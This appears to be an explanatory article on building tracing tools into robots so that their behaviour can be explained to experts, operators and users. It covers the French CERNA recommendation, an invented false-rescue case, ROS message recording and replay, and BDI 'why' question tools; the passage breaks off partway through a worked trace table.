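# Tracing tools built into robots at the design stage, and how they explain behaviour to experts, operators and users

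## The 2014 recommendation and the ideas it rests on

A tracing tool is software that records what happens inside a robot while it runs, so that people can later reconstruct and explain what the robot did. Engineers have long kept such records to find faults. *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014), an advisory report for robotics researchers by the French commission CERNA, recommends that researchers design tracing tools into a robot from the outset, and that the tools serve the people who work or live with the robot as well as those who build it. Allistene, an alliance of French research bodies, set up CERNA in late 2012 to consider the ethics of digital research.

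The recommendation, AUT-7, is the last of seven on robot autonomy. Researchers must integrate tracing tools from the robot's design onward ("dès la conception du robot"). The tools must make it possible to work out explanations, even limited ones ("même limitées"), at several levels, depending on whether they are for robotics experts, operators or users.

### The French text and the English one

The six members of the working group behind the report later summarised it in English in *Ethics in robotics research* (Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues, 2017). They changed the title of AUT-7 from "Traçage et explications" to "Traceability and Accounting", and wrote that the tools should facilitate "accounting and the explanation of robotic behavior". The French recommendation has no counterpart to "accounting". The English is also a little softer, since it says researchers "should develop" the tools,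 while the French says they "must integrate" them.

The new word probably has a French root. In its opening summary, CERNA describes tracing as the possibility of "rendre compte du comportement", and *rendre compte* can mean both to report on something and to answer for it. From here on, accounting means using a trace to establish what a robot did and why, so that somebody can answer for the result. CERNA had already named responsibility for harm as a reason for tracing before 2017, but the English version moved this purpose into the recommendation itself.

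The English wording was circulating before the article came out. In workshop slides titled *On the Ethics of Research in Robotics*, Chatila (2015), the head of the working group, promised an English version soon and shortened the recommendation to "Explanation of robot decisions to the operator". In May 2016 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee put nearly the same two sentences, including the word "accounting", into a draft report on robotics. The European Parliament (2017) kept them in a model "licence for designers", annexed to the resolution it adopted that February. In the body of the resolution, Parliament was more demanding. It called for advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind decisions, an idea close to the "ethical black box" that roboticists have proposed for accident investigation. It also held that people must always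 be able to get an AI system's computations in a form they can understand. Nobody reconciled this "always" with the "even if limited" in the annexed licence.

### What tracing is for, and where it stops

CERNA starts from the limits on what designers can predict. They can foresee what a driverless metro train will do, because it only regulates its speed along rails. A robot in a cluttered, changing place is harder to predict. Its measurements are uncertain, as are its interpretations of them and the effects of its movements, and its behaviour also changes if it learns from experience. Designers therefore cannot list in advance everything it will do. A trace partly makes up for this by letting them explain unforeseen behaviour afterwards.

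Three further reasons follow from this one. A trace helps engineers find the cause of a malfunction and improve the robot. CERNA also calls explanations a factor of quality and trust, though it warns elsewhere against blind trust in robots, so it can hardly mean that more trust is always better. When someone is harmed, explanations help determine how responsibility is divided. CERNA argues for these benefits but offers no experiment to show that tracing delivers any of them.

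CERNA included the words "même limitées" because it considers absolute tracing out of reach. Its glossary gives the example of a robot that passes an obstacle on the left. One ought to be able to trace the calculation that led to this choice and so understand the reason for it. CERNA calls this a hard problem in computing generally, for two reasons. First, results in computability theory imply that a program's output cannot always be explained. Second, the output depends on imprecise input data and on numerical constants in the algorithms whose effects are hard to spell out. Grinbaum and colleagues likewise call perfect tracing "an unreachable goal".

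CERNA does not say how limited an explanation may be before it stops counting as one. It specifies no tool, file format or test, so nobody can check whether a given robot complies with AUT-7. The omission was at least broadly deliberate, because the commission feared that fixed norms would soon go out of date and preferred to prompt researchers to think. Other bodies later set measurable requirements, notably the engineers' association IEEE in a transparency standard.

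### Operators, users and experts

CERNA defines two of its three audiences, operators and users. An operator is a professional in the robot's field of application who interacts with the robot to use its functions. Operators are not roboticists, but they have had suitable training to use and control the robot. The English summary adds that they have some knowledge of how the robot operates and take part in decisions. A user benefits from the robot's functions without knowing how they work inside, and has had no particular training.

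The same kind of machine can have an operator or a user. A person who buys a robot vacuum cleaner for home use is a user, while a professional cleaner with a cleaning robot is an operator. A surgeon who guides a surgical robot is also an operator. CERNA says the owner of a self-driving car could be either, depending on whether the driving licence comes to include training in switching the autonomous functions on and off.

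CERNA does not define "expert" beyond the phrase "experts de la robotique". The phrase most naturally refers to people who know how the robot is built, such as developers or robotics engineers.

### A robot that goes into rescue mode by mistake

CERNA observes that engineers can give a home robot the movements of first aid, and even some ability to estimate whether to begin them on its own initiative. But the robot may misread the scene and intervene when nobody needs help. CERNA therefore asks for "un excellent traçage" (excellent tracing) of the switch into rescue mode, both to improve the robot's behaviour and for reasons of responsibility.

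CERNA does not develop the case further, and the details that follow are invented. A robot is tidying the living room of a woman who lives alone. An operator at a monitoring centre supervises it and several other robots remotely. At 15:04 the woman lies down on the carpet to look for an earring under the sofa. The robot's vision software classifies her posture as a fall with a confidence of 0.83, above the designers' threshold of 0.80. The robot asks aloud whether she is all right. The radio is on, and the speech software detects no answer within ten seconds. The robot can either call the operator and wait or assist at once, and its software ranks assisting higher. The robot stops tidying, rolls up to the woman and takes hold of her shoulder to turn her on her side. She pulls away and sprains her wrist. The operator's screen shows an alert only when the robot's arm is already moving.

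### How a robot comes to act

CERNA defines a robot as a physical machine that acquires data through sensors such as cameras and laser rangefinders, interprets the data, determines and plans actions, and carries them out through motors and other actuators. "Decision" here means only that a program selects one action among several. Most robots combine quick reactions, linked closely to the sensors, with slower, longer-term planning. In the invented case, the mistake occurs at interpretation, when the robot classifies a posture as a fall, and the later steps may all have worked as designed.

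Separate programs usually do these jobs and have to communicate. Many robots use ROS, the Robot Operating System, open-source software for passing messages between programs. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes its second generation. Each program runs as a "node". A camera node publishes its images on a named channel, or "topic", to which any other node can subscribe. Nodes can also send each other direct requests or start long tasks, such as driving across a room, that report progress and can be cancelled.

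A developer can observe any topic by subscribing to it, without changing the rest of the system, which makes recording easy. But a recorder captures only what the nodes publish. If the node that ranked the two plans publishes only the movement it selected, the rejected call to the operator is not recorded, and later analysis of the messages cannot recover it. This is a practical reason to build in tracing "from the design stage".

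How much a designer can record also depends on how the choice itself is programmed.

A behaviour tree is a tree of conditions and actions that software checks repeatedly. As Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) explain in *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, a signal called the "tick" travels down from the root at regular intervals, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or running. A *sequence* node works through its children in order and stops at any child that fails or is still running. A *fallback* node tries its children in order until one succeeds or is running. In their example, a robot must find a ball, pick it up and place it. A fallback inside the picking step makes the robot approach the ball only if it is not already close.

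The home robot's tree could have a fallback at the root, with rescue as its first child and tidying as its second. The rescue branch is a sequence: *person fallen?*, *no answer?*, *assist*. On an ordinary day the first condition fails, so the tick moves on to tidying. At 15:04 both conditions succeed, so *assist* runs and the tick doesn't reach tidying. Every tick starts again from the root, so a robot can jump to a distant part of the tree without any explicit link between the two parts, as *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out. An investigator has to work out the reason for the jump from the results the conditions returned.

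State machines, an older and still very common alternative to behaviour trees, make the link explicit because a named event moves the robot from a "tidying" state to a "rescue" state. According to *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026), they traditionally need more states and transitions to react as flexibly as a tree, but avoid the overhead of constant ticking. The same paper notes that behaviour trees are widely used in Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2. People can read both kinds of plan, which *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) describes as a strong advantage over neural networks.

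**BDI agents.** A BDI agent is a program that chooses actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which are stored as entries in its memory. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) defines beliefs as what the program holds about the world, desires as its goals, and intentions as the plans it has committed to. Such agents can be small. In *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms* (2026), one steers a small robot through a maze. Line sensors detect junctions and open paths, the readings become beliefs, and the agent uses them to pick the next move. A BDI version of the home robot would add the belief that the resident has fallen, adopt the goal of making her safe, and select the plan to assist. A tracing tool can record each of these steps by the name it already has.

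**Learned networks** replace written rules with training on examples. The most ambitious kind for robots is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into robot movements. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, note that widely publicised demonstrations of these models often show household work such as cleaning and preparing meals. CERNA wrote before these models existed, when robots that made non-trivial decisions were mostly laboratory prototypes. If one such network controlled the home robot from camera to arm, the program would not need a line containing "fallen" or a list of plans that ranked calling the operator second. A recorder could store the images, the instruction, the movements and millions of intermediate numbers without capturing the reason for the robot's behaviour.

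Robots often mix these methods. A readable behaviour tree may rely on a learned network to evaluate the condition *person fallen?*. A record of the tree will then show which condition triggered the rescue, but not why the network wrongly classified a woman looking for an earring as a casualty.

### Trace, log, explanation and transparency

Several terms in this field overlap, so it helps to separate their meanings. CERNA itself uses *traçage* for both the record and the explanation of a decision.

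A *log* is anything a program writes down as it runs, such as battery levels, error codes or start-up messages. A *trace* is a time-ordered record of events inside the robot, made while it runs, from which someone can reconstruct its behaviour. A set of logs may not meet this stricter definition. Some entries in a trace are *decision events*, which record a step in the robot's decision-making, such as changing a belief, selecting a plan or rejecting an option. The lower rank given to "call the operator" at 15:04 would be one example.

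An *explanation* is a selection from the trace that shows why something happened, in a form that a given person can use. "I thought you had fallen and I heard no reply" leaves out nearly everything in the record, but it may be enough for the woman on the carpet. *Transparency* is the broadest term and covers whatever lets people find out how a robot works and why it acts, including documentation and published code. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* welcomed the clause on tracing tools as an answer to worries about transparency. Tracing can support transparency, but a manufacturer could publish all of a robot's software without recording what happened at 15:04, or keep a complete trace and show it to nobody.

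### What each person would ask

After the false rescue, the expert wants to know which part failed. To find out, the expert asks what the camera showed, why the posture scored 0.83, whether the woman answered, whether the radio drowned her out, and why assistance ranked above a call. The expert needs numbers and component names to answer these questions, and knows how to use them.

The operator more urgently needs to know what state the robot is in now, what it will do next, and how to stop it. CERNA separately recommends that the operator be kept aware of the robot's decisions, so that the operator never believes the robot is in one state when it is in another. Later the operator will also ask why the alert came so late, and whether the other robots under supervision might do the same.

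The woman would probably ask why the robot grabbed her, and whether it will do so again the next time she lies on the floor. Wachowiak and colleagues provide some evidence on which of those questions matters more. They showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing household tasks, and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want to ask the robot. Self-described novices tended to ask about simple facts, such as what the robot had done. Participants rated questions about how the robot would handle difficult situations, and how it makes sure that its actions are correct, as the most important. Why-questions had the second-lowest average rating. However, the participants had not been hurt by the robots they were asked about, and only a few of the scenarios involved a failure, so the order may well change after an accident.

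## What a trace must record, and why it is designed in

Nobody can answer the questions that follow the false rescue unless the robot has saved the right information. A full trace has several layers, from raw sensor readings up to the commands that people gave. For the home robot, a few seconds of it might look like this (the entries are fictional, like the case itself):

| Time | Layer | Entry |
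|---|---|---|
| 15:04:06.9 | Sensor data | Camera image 81,442; sound from the microphone |
| 15:04:07.0 | Interpretation | Person fallen, confidence 0.83 (threshold 0.80) |
| 15:04:07.4 | Message | To the loudspeaker: "Are you all right?" |
| 15:04:17.4 | Interpretation | No answer in 10 seconds; background noise high |
| 15:04:17.5 | Decision event | Assist at once, score 0.74: selected. Call operator and wait, score 0.69: rejected |
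| 15:04:17.6 | Message | To the wheels: approach person |
| 15:04:22.8 | Motor command | Arm: reach for shoulder |
| 15:04:23.1 | Message | To the operator's screen: "Rescue in progress" |
| Whole period | Versions and human commands | Fall detector 4.2; no command from the operator |

### Sensor data and motor commands

The bottom layer records what the sensors measured and what the motors did, which lets an expert establish physical facts. The microphone may have picked up an answer from the woman despite the noise of the radio, and force readings from the arm show how hard the robot was pulling when she sprained her wrist. The layer does not record how the software interpreted the data. An expert who watches the video sees a woman looking for something under a sofa, which makes the rescue more puzzling.

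Raw data also fill a disk quickly. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han, Norton and colleagues, 2019) cites 2012 figures for HERB, a research robot that typically produced 0.1 gigabytes a minute and 0.5 at peak times. At the typical rate, a one-terabyte disk fills in about a week. The robot can then overwrite its oldest data, but it may lose important information.

### Messages and ROS bags

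The next layer is the messages that the robot's programs send each other. ROS developers record them in files called bags. A bag contains timestamped messages from the topics the developer selected, and the developer can play it back to send the same messages on the same topics again.

A bag from 15:04 would give the expert the order of events. It would also show that the robot sent the alert 5.6 seconds after choosing to assist, so the delay the operator complained about arose in the robot and not in the connection to the monitoring centre. But the bag would not contain any score that no program had published.

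Han and colleagues also found bags hard to search. Ordinary text logs were no better, because they don't link an entry like "person fallen" to the image it was based on. They recommend keeping summaries in a database, each with a reference to the raw data it came from. A user could then get a short answer, and an expert could trace the same entry back to the image.

A hospital project called ROPOD took message recording further while developing wheeled robots to move beds and trolleys in places where a robot technician would often be absent. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's "robotic black box", a separate device that monitors a robot's data traffic without interfering with it. The paper's newest references date from 2018, so the work probably predates publication by some years.

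The prototype was a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, with a database on its memory card. A configuration file listed the data to record and the maximum recording rate. For each source, a filter dropped insignificant changes, converted the remaining data to a common format and added a timestamp if the data had none. After a mission, the robot was to return to its charging station and copy everything to a central server.

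Small monitoring programs ran alongside. For a laser scanner, one checked whether the computer still recognised the device and another checked whether it was still sending measurements. An early set of rules linked symptoms to causes. One rule was that a motor was broken if the robot reported errors at start-up and one of its wheels turned freely. A remote technician could plot the recorded data, look up the state of each component and start a test on the robot, while a person on site compared the robot's behaviour with a diagram of the expected steps.

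Mitrevski and colleagues had tried all this only in a laboratory that imitated the hospital, and they don't report how many faults technicians found or how quickly. The design is suited to finding which part is broken. But in the false rescue no part was broken. The camera, microphone and arm all worked, so a technician with a ROPOD-style screen would have seen no fault.

### Interpretations

An interpretation is what the software infers from its data, such as "person fallen, confidence 0.83". With this entry and the image, the expert can tell that the mistake was in the classification, because the picture was clear. The expert can also see that the case was close, since with a threshold of 0.85 the robot would have gone on tidying.

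Some real robots have to make similar judgements. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes one that patrols a rehabilitation unit and alerts staff on their phones if, for instance, a patient is lying on the floor. Staff can then ask for an explanation. Because this robot calls people and does not touch the patient, a false alarm mostly just takes up a nurse's time. The same paper includes a kitchen robot, and its sample question about a detection error is "Why did you choose the apple instead of the pear?", which nobody could answer from a record of arm movements.

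A label and a number don't show how the software arrived at them. TraceBot, a European project on robots for pharmaceutical laboratories, tried to record more of that process. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) calls the result "semantic execution tracing", meaning the trace describes events in terms of objects, beliefs and tasks as well as raw numbers.

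TraceBot's vision software arranges several image-analysis methods in a tree that works like a behaviour tree. The trace lists the methods the software tried, their order, their intermediate results and the reason for each change of method. If one method returns a low confidence, for example, the software may switch to another, and the trace records both the low confidence and the switch. This is particularly useful for transparent objects, which are hard to detect.

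The framework also records expectations. Before the robot acts, a detailed simulation of the laboratory (a "digital twin") predicts the result. The simulation copies the robot's movements as they happen, and the software then compares the predicted scene with the observed one and records differences and possible causes. A home robot that did this might have predicted that the woman would lie quietly on her side. When she pulled away, the trace would have recorded the mismatch. This would not have prevented the injury to her wrist, but it would have suggested to the expert that the robot had misinterpreted the situation.

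Another component, RobAuditor, checks on request whether a task went as it should. Each check returns a verdict, a confidence level, an explanation and possibly a recovery plan. RobAuditor compiles these results into an audit trail. The database identifies each record by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the record's contents, so people can detect later changes.

Alt and colleagues write that the framework produces "complete documentation of robot reasoning processes". They give no measurements to support this, and refer to a separate paper for an evaluation on sterility testing. "Complete" also seems too strong. The trace can show that the software rated one vision method unreliable and switched to another, but if a method is a neural network, how it reached its answer remains unclear.

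### Decision events

A robot that classifies a person as fallen could still call for help and wait, so interpretations alone don't explain the rescue. The operator also needs the decision event at 15:04:17.5, which shows that the robot had the option of calling for help and that this option scored 0.05 lower than the one it chose.

In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) attach a logger to each BDI agent. It records what the agent perceives, the messages it receives, changes to its beliefs and its set of plans, and the plan it selects. It also tracks the status of goals, intentions and actions, such as when an intention is waiting or an action fails. Their list does not mention the plans the agent passed over, so the rejected call would need its own entry.

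A decision event can look reasonable and still rest on a false belief. Assisting at once might be the right choice if a person had fallen and could not reply, but the robot may be wrong in believing that this has happened. The event also doesn't record why the designers weighted the two options as they did. The expert has to learn that from design documents or from the designers.

### Versions, settings and human commands

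The same image can lead to different behaviour after a software update, so a trace must record the version of each program and trained network, along with settings such as the 0.80 threshold. Operators need these entries to work out whether other robots might do the same. Any robot that runs fall detector 4.2 with the same threshold might. Alt and colleagues go further and pack the software for each virtual laboratory into a container, a self-contained bundle of programs and libraries that other researchers can download and run.

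The trace should also record human commands. If it contains none from the operator between 15:04:07 and 15:04:23, and the recording has no gaps, the robot began the rescue autonomously. Without a record of commands, an investigator could not rule out that somebody at the monitoring centre had started the rescue. The absence of a command does not show what the operator knew at the time or whether they were busy with another robot.

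### The argument for the design stage

AUT-7 does not say why engineers could not add tracing tools later. The layers suggest an argument:

1. The reasons for a choice exist only briefly. The scores 0.74 and 0.69 sit in the robot's memory until the program overwrites them, perhaps a tenth of a second later.
2. Ordinary logs keep outputs, such as messages, movements and errors.
3. Outputs do not determine reasons. The robot would have moved in the same way if its connection had been down and it could not call anyone, or if its designers had never given it the option of calling.
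4. So if the robot does not record its reasons while it computes them, people may be unable to recover them.
5. Only the program that makes the choice has access to the reasons, so its designers must make it record or publish them.

Strictly, this shows only that the tools must be in place before the incident, not that they must be there from the first day of design. ROPOD's black box was meant to fit different robots with small modifications. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a tracing framework that engineers can wrap around existing software, arguing that most modern robots already store detected objects, changes of belief and candidate actions for debugging. Where that is true, adding a recorder later may be fairly easy.

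Tracing is harder if a program publishes only its final choice, or if one neural network controls the robot from camera to arm. Engineers settle much of this when they divide the robot's software into parts, so they may decide whether tracing is possible without having thought about it. That is a good reason to discuss tracing early.

### Recording the inputs and replaying the software

A more serious objection to the fourth step is that a program computes its reasons from its inputs. If the robot saved all its inputs, an engineer could run the same software again, stop it at 15:04:17.5 and read the two scores. Nobody would need to guess beforehand which reasons would matter. The engineer could also try variations, such as the same scene without the radio.

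Replay can work well for a single program. If an engineer feeds image 81,442 to fall detector 4.2 on the same kind of computer, the detector should return 0.83 again. Replay requires the same inputs in the same order, the same software and settings, the same initial memory contents and the same random numbers. A whole robot is much less likely to meet these conditions.

Timing is the least obvious obstacle. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest objects detected in camera images. At 40 milliseconds, the planner normally uses the result from image 3. If the detector takes slightly longer than usual, that result is not ready and the planner uses the one from image 2. If that command causes a fault, the fault may not reappear when engineers repeat the test.

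Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, measured how much the order of events can vary. They ran a benchmark modelled on self-driving software twenty times with the same workload, for 60 seconds each time. One of its 24 nodes, a planner, receives messages on six topics, which form fifteen pairs. For twelve of these pairs, the share of planning cycles in which one topic's message came first shifted by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed. The planner therefore worked with different information from run to run.

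The experiment used repeated live runs, not replays of a bag, and the benchmark's nodes do dummy arithmetic instead of driving a car, so it doesn't show how often a replay would end in a different decision. But the causes it exposed can also affect a replay. A bag preserves the messages' content, but the order in which the programs process them still depends on the computer's workload and when each program started. Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSLCPP* that even the simulated clock in ROS 2 does not guarantee this order.

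Engineers can remove the variation. Huang and colleagues fix when each component reads its inputs and writes its outputs, however long the computation takes. They prove that the same inputs then always produce the same behaviour in the application, provided that each component always computes the same result from the same inputs. Teper and colleagues use Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating programs, to order events by a logical clock instead of by arrival, and the order stayed the same in all twenty of their runs.

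The method also slowed the system's response. Once the system had settled, the average time from sensor to control signal was about 101 milliseconds in every run, compared with 3 to 87 milliseconds under ordinary ROS 2, depending on the run. The method also excludes some ROS features, such as several programs publishing on one topic.

Such a method helps explain the false rescue only if the home robot was already using it at 15:04, so replay, like the recording of decision events, must be set up before the incident. If engineers apply the method afterwards in a simulator, they get a run they can repeat exactly, but it may not be the run in which the woman sprained her wrist.

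Other obstacles to replay are simpler. Some planning and learning methods draw random numbers, so the robot has to save the starting value of its random number generator. Alt and colleagues warn that decimal calculations can give slightly different results on different processors. A tiny difference is harmless at a confidence of 0.83 but could reverse the decision at 0.8000001. If the manufacturer has retrained the fall detector since the accident and kept no copy of version 4.2, a replay might return 0.64, and the simulated robot would carry on tidying.

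Data may also be missing because the robot overwrote the images or nobody selected the right topic to record. Once a replay departs from the original run, the saved images no longer match it. Images taken as the robot rolled towards the woman are of little use if the replayed robot has stayed by the bookshelf.

The objection weakens the fourth step, because a well-prepared replay can recover reasons that nobody thought to record, which decision events cannot do. But a replay takes an engineer and some time, and the operator needs to know at 15:04:23 why an arm is moving. Designers therefore have reason to record decision events for the questions they can foresee, and to save inputs and software versions for the questions they cannot.

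### Recording the rejected options: the TRACE framework

Temel's framework, TRACE (Transparent Reasoning Architecture for Credible Execution), records the reasons for each choice. For every object it detects, the robot saves a category, a position, a confidence and the evidence, including which sensor contributed and how much. A graph then links these objects to conclusions such as "aisle blocked". When the robot selects an action, it saves the alternatives, the rationale and the conditions under which it would have acted differently. Finally, it compares the intended movement with the actual one and adds a timestamp.

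In one example, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The rationale gives the distance and a collision risk of 0.70. Two further entries record that the robot would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. A similar entry for the false rescue could read "would continue tidying if confidence < 0.80", so the expert would not have to search the code.

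Temel scores such a trace in three ways:

- *Evidence traceability* is the share of the factors in a decision that a documented chain connects to a sensor reading.
- *Temporal continuity* is the share of a period that the record covers without gaps.
- *Decision reconstructability* is the percentage of decisions for which the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale. If any of these is missing, the decision scores zero.

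The test took place in a simulated warehouse of 50 by 30 metres, where a robot made ten decisions a second. It covered five situations, ranging from a clear path to a forklift on a collision course, with 100 decisions in each, or 50 seconds of robot time in total. Temel reports 98.6% for traceability, 99.0% for continuity and 98.1% for reconstructability.

The last figure doesn't match the paper's count. Temel states that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which gives 95.4%. The average over the five situations is 98.1%, but it includes values such as 96.6%, which are impossible if each of 100 decisions counts as either reconstructable or not. The calculation may have given partial credit. The continuity scores for the five situations also average 99.8%, not 99.0%.

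A bigger problem is that the scores largely reflect Temel's own assumptions. The simulation cut the rationale short in 2% of cases and failed to produce the "would have acted differently" conditions in 2.5%. These add up to 4.5%, close to the 4.6% of records that turned out incomplete. The test therefore shows that the software runs and that the scores respond to missing entries, but not how often entries would go missing on a real robot.

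The comparison with other methods is weaker still. Temel gives traceability scores of 25–30% for LIME and 30–35% for SHAP, two methods that estimate which parts of an input most influenced a model's output. Temel estimated these scores from what the methods are designed to do, without running them. Neither is meant to keep a log, so both score zero for continuity. A comparison with a ROS bag or TraceBot would have been more informative. Temel acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether investigators find the reconstructions useful.

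TRACE added 0.12 milliseconds to each decision, which is 0.12% of the 100-millisecond cycle at ten decisions a second. Temel rounds the time to 0.1 milliseconds but calls it approximately 1% of the available computation budget. That percentage would be right only if the software could use about 10 milliseconds of each cycle, and Temel mentions no such limit. The overhead is small either way, but it was measured in a simulation and could be different on a robot's own computer. It would also rise in busier scenes. Temel writes that it grows in proportion to the number of objects and candidate actions, but in the paper's complexity analysis it grows with the square of the number of candidate actions.

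One robot needs only modest storage. At 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, TRACE would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day, whereas HERB's raw data would come to about 144 gigabytes. For 100,000 robots over six months, however, Temel calculates more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) before compression. The proposed remedy is to keep full detail for 24 hours, then complete records only of flagged decisions and summaries of the rest. If the woman sprains her wrist on a Friday and complains on the Monday, and the rescue has not been flagged by then, the record of the rejected call to the operator may already be gone.

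## How a why-question is answered from a trace

To answer "why did you grab me?", a program has to pick out a handful of entries from the trace of the false rescue, among thousands of others about images, wheels and battery levels. Most tools find the event the person asked about, step back to the events that directly caused it, and repeat the step for each cause until they reach a sensible place to stop. One or two steps may be enough to tell the woman on the carpet that the robot took hold of her because it believed she had fallen. An expert will want to go further back, to the confidence of 0.83 and the image behind it.

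The hard part is identifying an event's direct causes. The entry just before an arm movement might concern the battery and have nothing to do with the movement, so the tool needs a rule for each type of event to pick out the earlier events that caused it.

### The Whyline, a tool for programmers

Programmers could use traces to answer why-questions before such tools were built into robots. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (Ko and Myers, 2010) describes the Java Whyline, which records a program while it runs. A programmer can then click on something the program displayed and choose a question about it. Ko and Myers had found that programmers' first guesses about the cause of a fault were wrong almost 90% of the time. With the Whyline, programmers start from what they can see and don't have to guess which code to inspect.

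In one example, a painting program draws a line in the wrong colour. The programmer clicks on the line and asks why it has that colour. The Whyline traces back from the instruction that drew the line to the one that created the colour, where the programmer sees that the code takes the blue component from the green slider. At each step the programmer can ask where a value came from or what made the instruction run. The tool works out only the part of the chain the programmer asks to see, so answers appear almost at once.

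Ko and Myers, in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, reported an experiment with 20 master's students in software engineering. The students had 30 minutes to find the cause of each of two real faults in a program of 150,000 lines. Ten used the Whyline and ten used a conventional debugger with the same screen layout. All ten Whyline users solved the first task, compared with three debugger users. Four Whyline users and no debugger users solved the harder second task. The sample was small, and the students did not know the program beforehand and could not edit the code to test ideas, as programmers often do. Whyline users also tended to find the faulty code without understanding what was wrong with it, because the tool has no information about what the program was meant to do.

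The method does not transfer directly to a robot. The Whyline records individual assignments and branches, so it suits programs that run briefly before the fault appears, but a home robot may have been running for days. Its answers also point to lines of code, which the woman would not understand.

### From lines of code to beliefs and plans

A trace of a BDI agent can record larger and more meaningful units. *Debugging is explaining* (Hindriks, 2012) proposed answering why-questions about agent programs using the concepts programmers write them in. For example, an agent chooses actions based on its beliefs, so a belief can help explain an action. The proposal was informal, and apparently nobody had implemented it when *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) defined the questions and answers exactly and presented a prototype.

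For Winikoff, explaining why an agent did something means naming an earlier point where a different choice was possible and would not have led to the same action. Almost every action has many such points, so the tool gives the nearest ones, and the programmer can ask "why?" again about any of them. The chain ends at the goal that the programmer gave the agent at the start.

Applied to the home robot, the definition gives four kinds of reason for taking hold of the woman's shoulder:

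- The robot had adopted the goal of making her safe.
- The condition of the plan to assist was true.
- Every plan that the robot would have tried first either did not apply or had already failed.
- The earlier steps of the plan, such as rolling up to her, had succeeded.

Winikoff demonstrates the tool on a simulated agent that collects coloured blocks. The agent tries to pick up a block while already holding a blue one, and fails. The programmer asks why it tried. One reason given is that the agent believed it was not holding *that* block. The programmer asks why it believed this, and learns that the belief had been true since the program started. This seems odd for a condition meant to stop the agent from picking up two blocks, and it leads the programmer to the mistake. The plan checks only that the agent is not holding the block it is about to pick up, when it should check that the agent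 is holding no block at all. The prototype produced all the answers in a logical notation, which Winikoff translated into English. Winikoff left tests with programmers to later work.

### The "Why did you do that?" button

*The "Why did you do that?" Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, adapts these methods for people who do not program. The prototype, presented in Montreal in May 2019, explains the behaviour of agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. It builds on earlier work which found that a trace of changes to an agent's beliefs and goals is enough to reconstruct a run, with much less overhead than saving the agent's full state at every step.

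In Gwendolen, an intention is a list of steps that the agent still has to carry out, together with the event that gave rise to each step. The general tracing framework records eight types of event:

1. creating an intention
2. selecting an intention to work on next
3. finding that a plan's condition is true
4. selecting a plan
5. carrying out an action
6. adding or removing a goal
7. adding or removing a belief
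8. adding steps to an intention or removing them

For Gwendolen, the tool also records each set of applicable plans, the plans the agent could have chosen at that moment. Some of the eight types overlap in this language. For instance, a Gwendolen agent creates an intention whenever it changes a belief, so the tool records most belief changes as new intentions.

The tool computes answers with a function, why(*event*, *trace*). The function is recursive, which means that its answer for one event can include its own answer for an earlier one. Slightly simplified, its rules are:

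- why(*action*) = the agent had selected a plan that contains the action, because why(*selecting that plan*).
- why(*selecting a plan*) = the plan's condition was true, and a new belief or goal had triggered the plan.
- why(*goal*) = the agent had selected a plan that contains adding the goal, because why(*selecting that plan*); or the agent had the goal from the start.
- why(*belief*) = the agent had created an intention to add the belief, because why(*creating that intention*); or the agent had the belief from the start.
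- why(*creating an intention*) = the agent perceived something, or a selected plan called for the intention, or it was there from the start.

If several earlier events fit a rule, the function takes the most recent.

Searching the whole trace for the plan behind an action would cause errors, because a Gwendolen agent works on several intentions in turn. It may carry out one step of a rescue, then a step of another task, then return to the rescue. Each intention therefore has an identity number, which the tool stores with that intention's events. The function looks for the plan only among events with the same number as the action. Winikoff's definitions did not yet cover agents that switch between intentions.

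The recursion could continue back to the moment someone switched the robot on, so Koeman and colleagues end an answer by default once it has given the reason for selecting a plan or the reason for creating an intention. Users who want more can click on part of the answer. The tool also omits a reason that Winikoff includes, that the earlier steps of the plan had succeeded, because Koeman and colleagues doubt that users would consider this part of an explanation.

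Finally, a dictionary turns program terms into phrases. An entry might pair "state(X)" with "the robot is in state X". Somebody has to write these entries for each application, but the wording for the programming language's own symbols, such as "added the goal" for "+!", only needs to be written once. Newer systems sometimes use a language model to write the sentences.

### One question, worked by hand

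Suppose the home robot were a Gwendolen agent. Part of its trace could look like this, with routine entries left out (the plans and step numbers are invented):

| Step | Intention | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | 7 | Intention created from perception: add belief fallen(resident) |
| 340 | 9 | Intention created from perception: add belief no_answer(resident) |
| 346 | 10 | Plan "respond to silence" selected; it contains adding the goal safe(resident) |
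| 347 | 10 | Goal safe(resident) added |
| 350 | 10 | Condition of plan "assist" true: fallen(resident), no_answer(resident) |
| 351 | 10 | Applicable plans: "assist", "call operator" |
| 352 | 10 | Plan "assist" selected; it contains approach(resident), hold(shoulder) |
| 356 | 4 | Plan "save power" selected; it contains dim(screen) |
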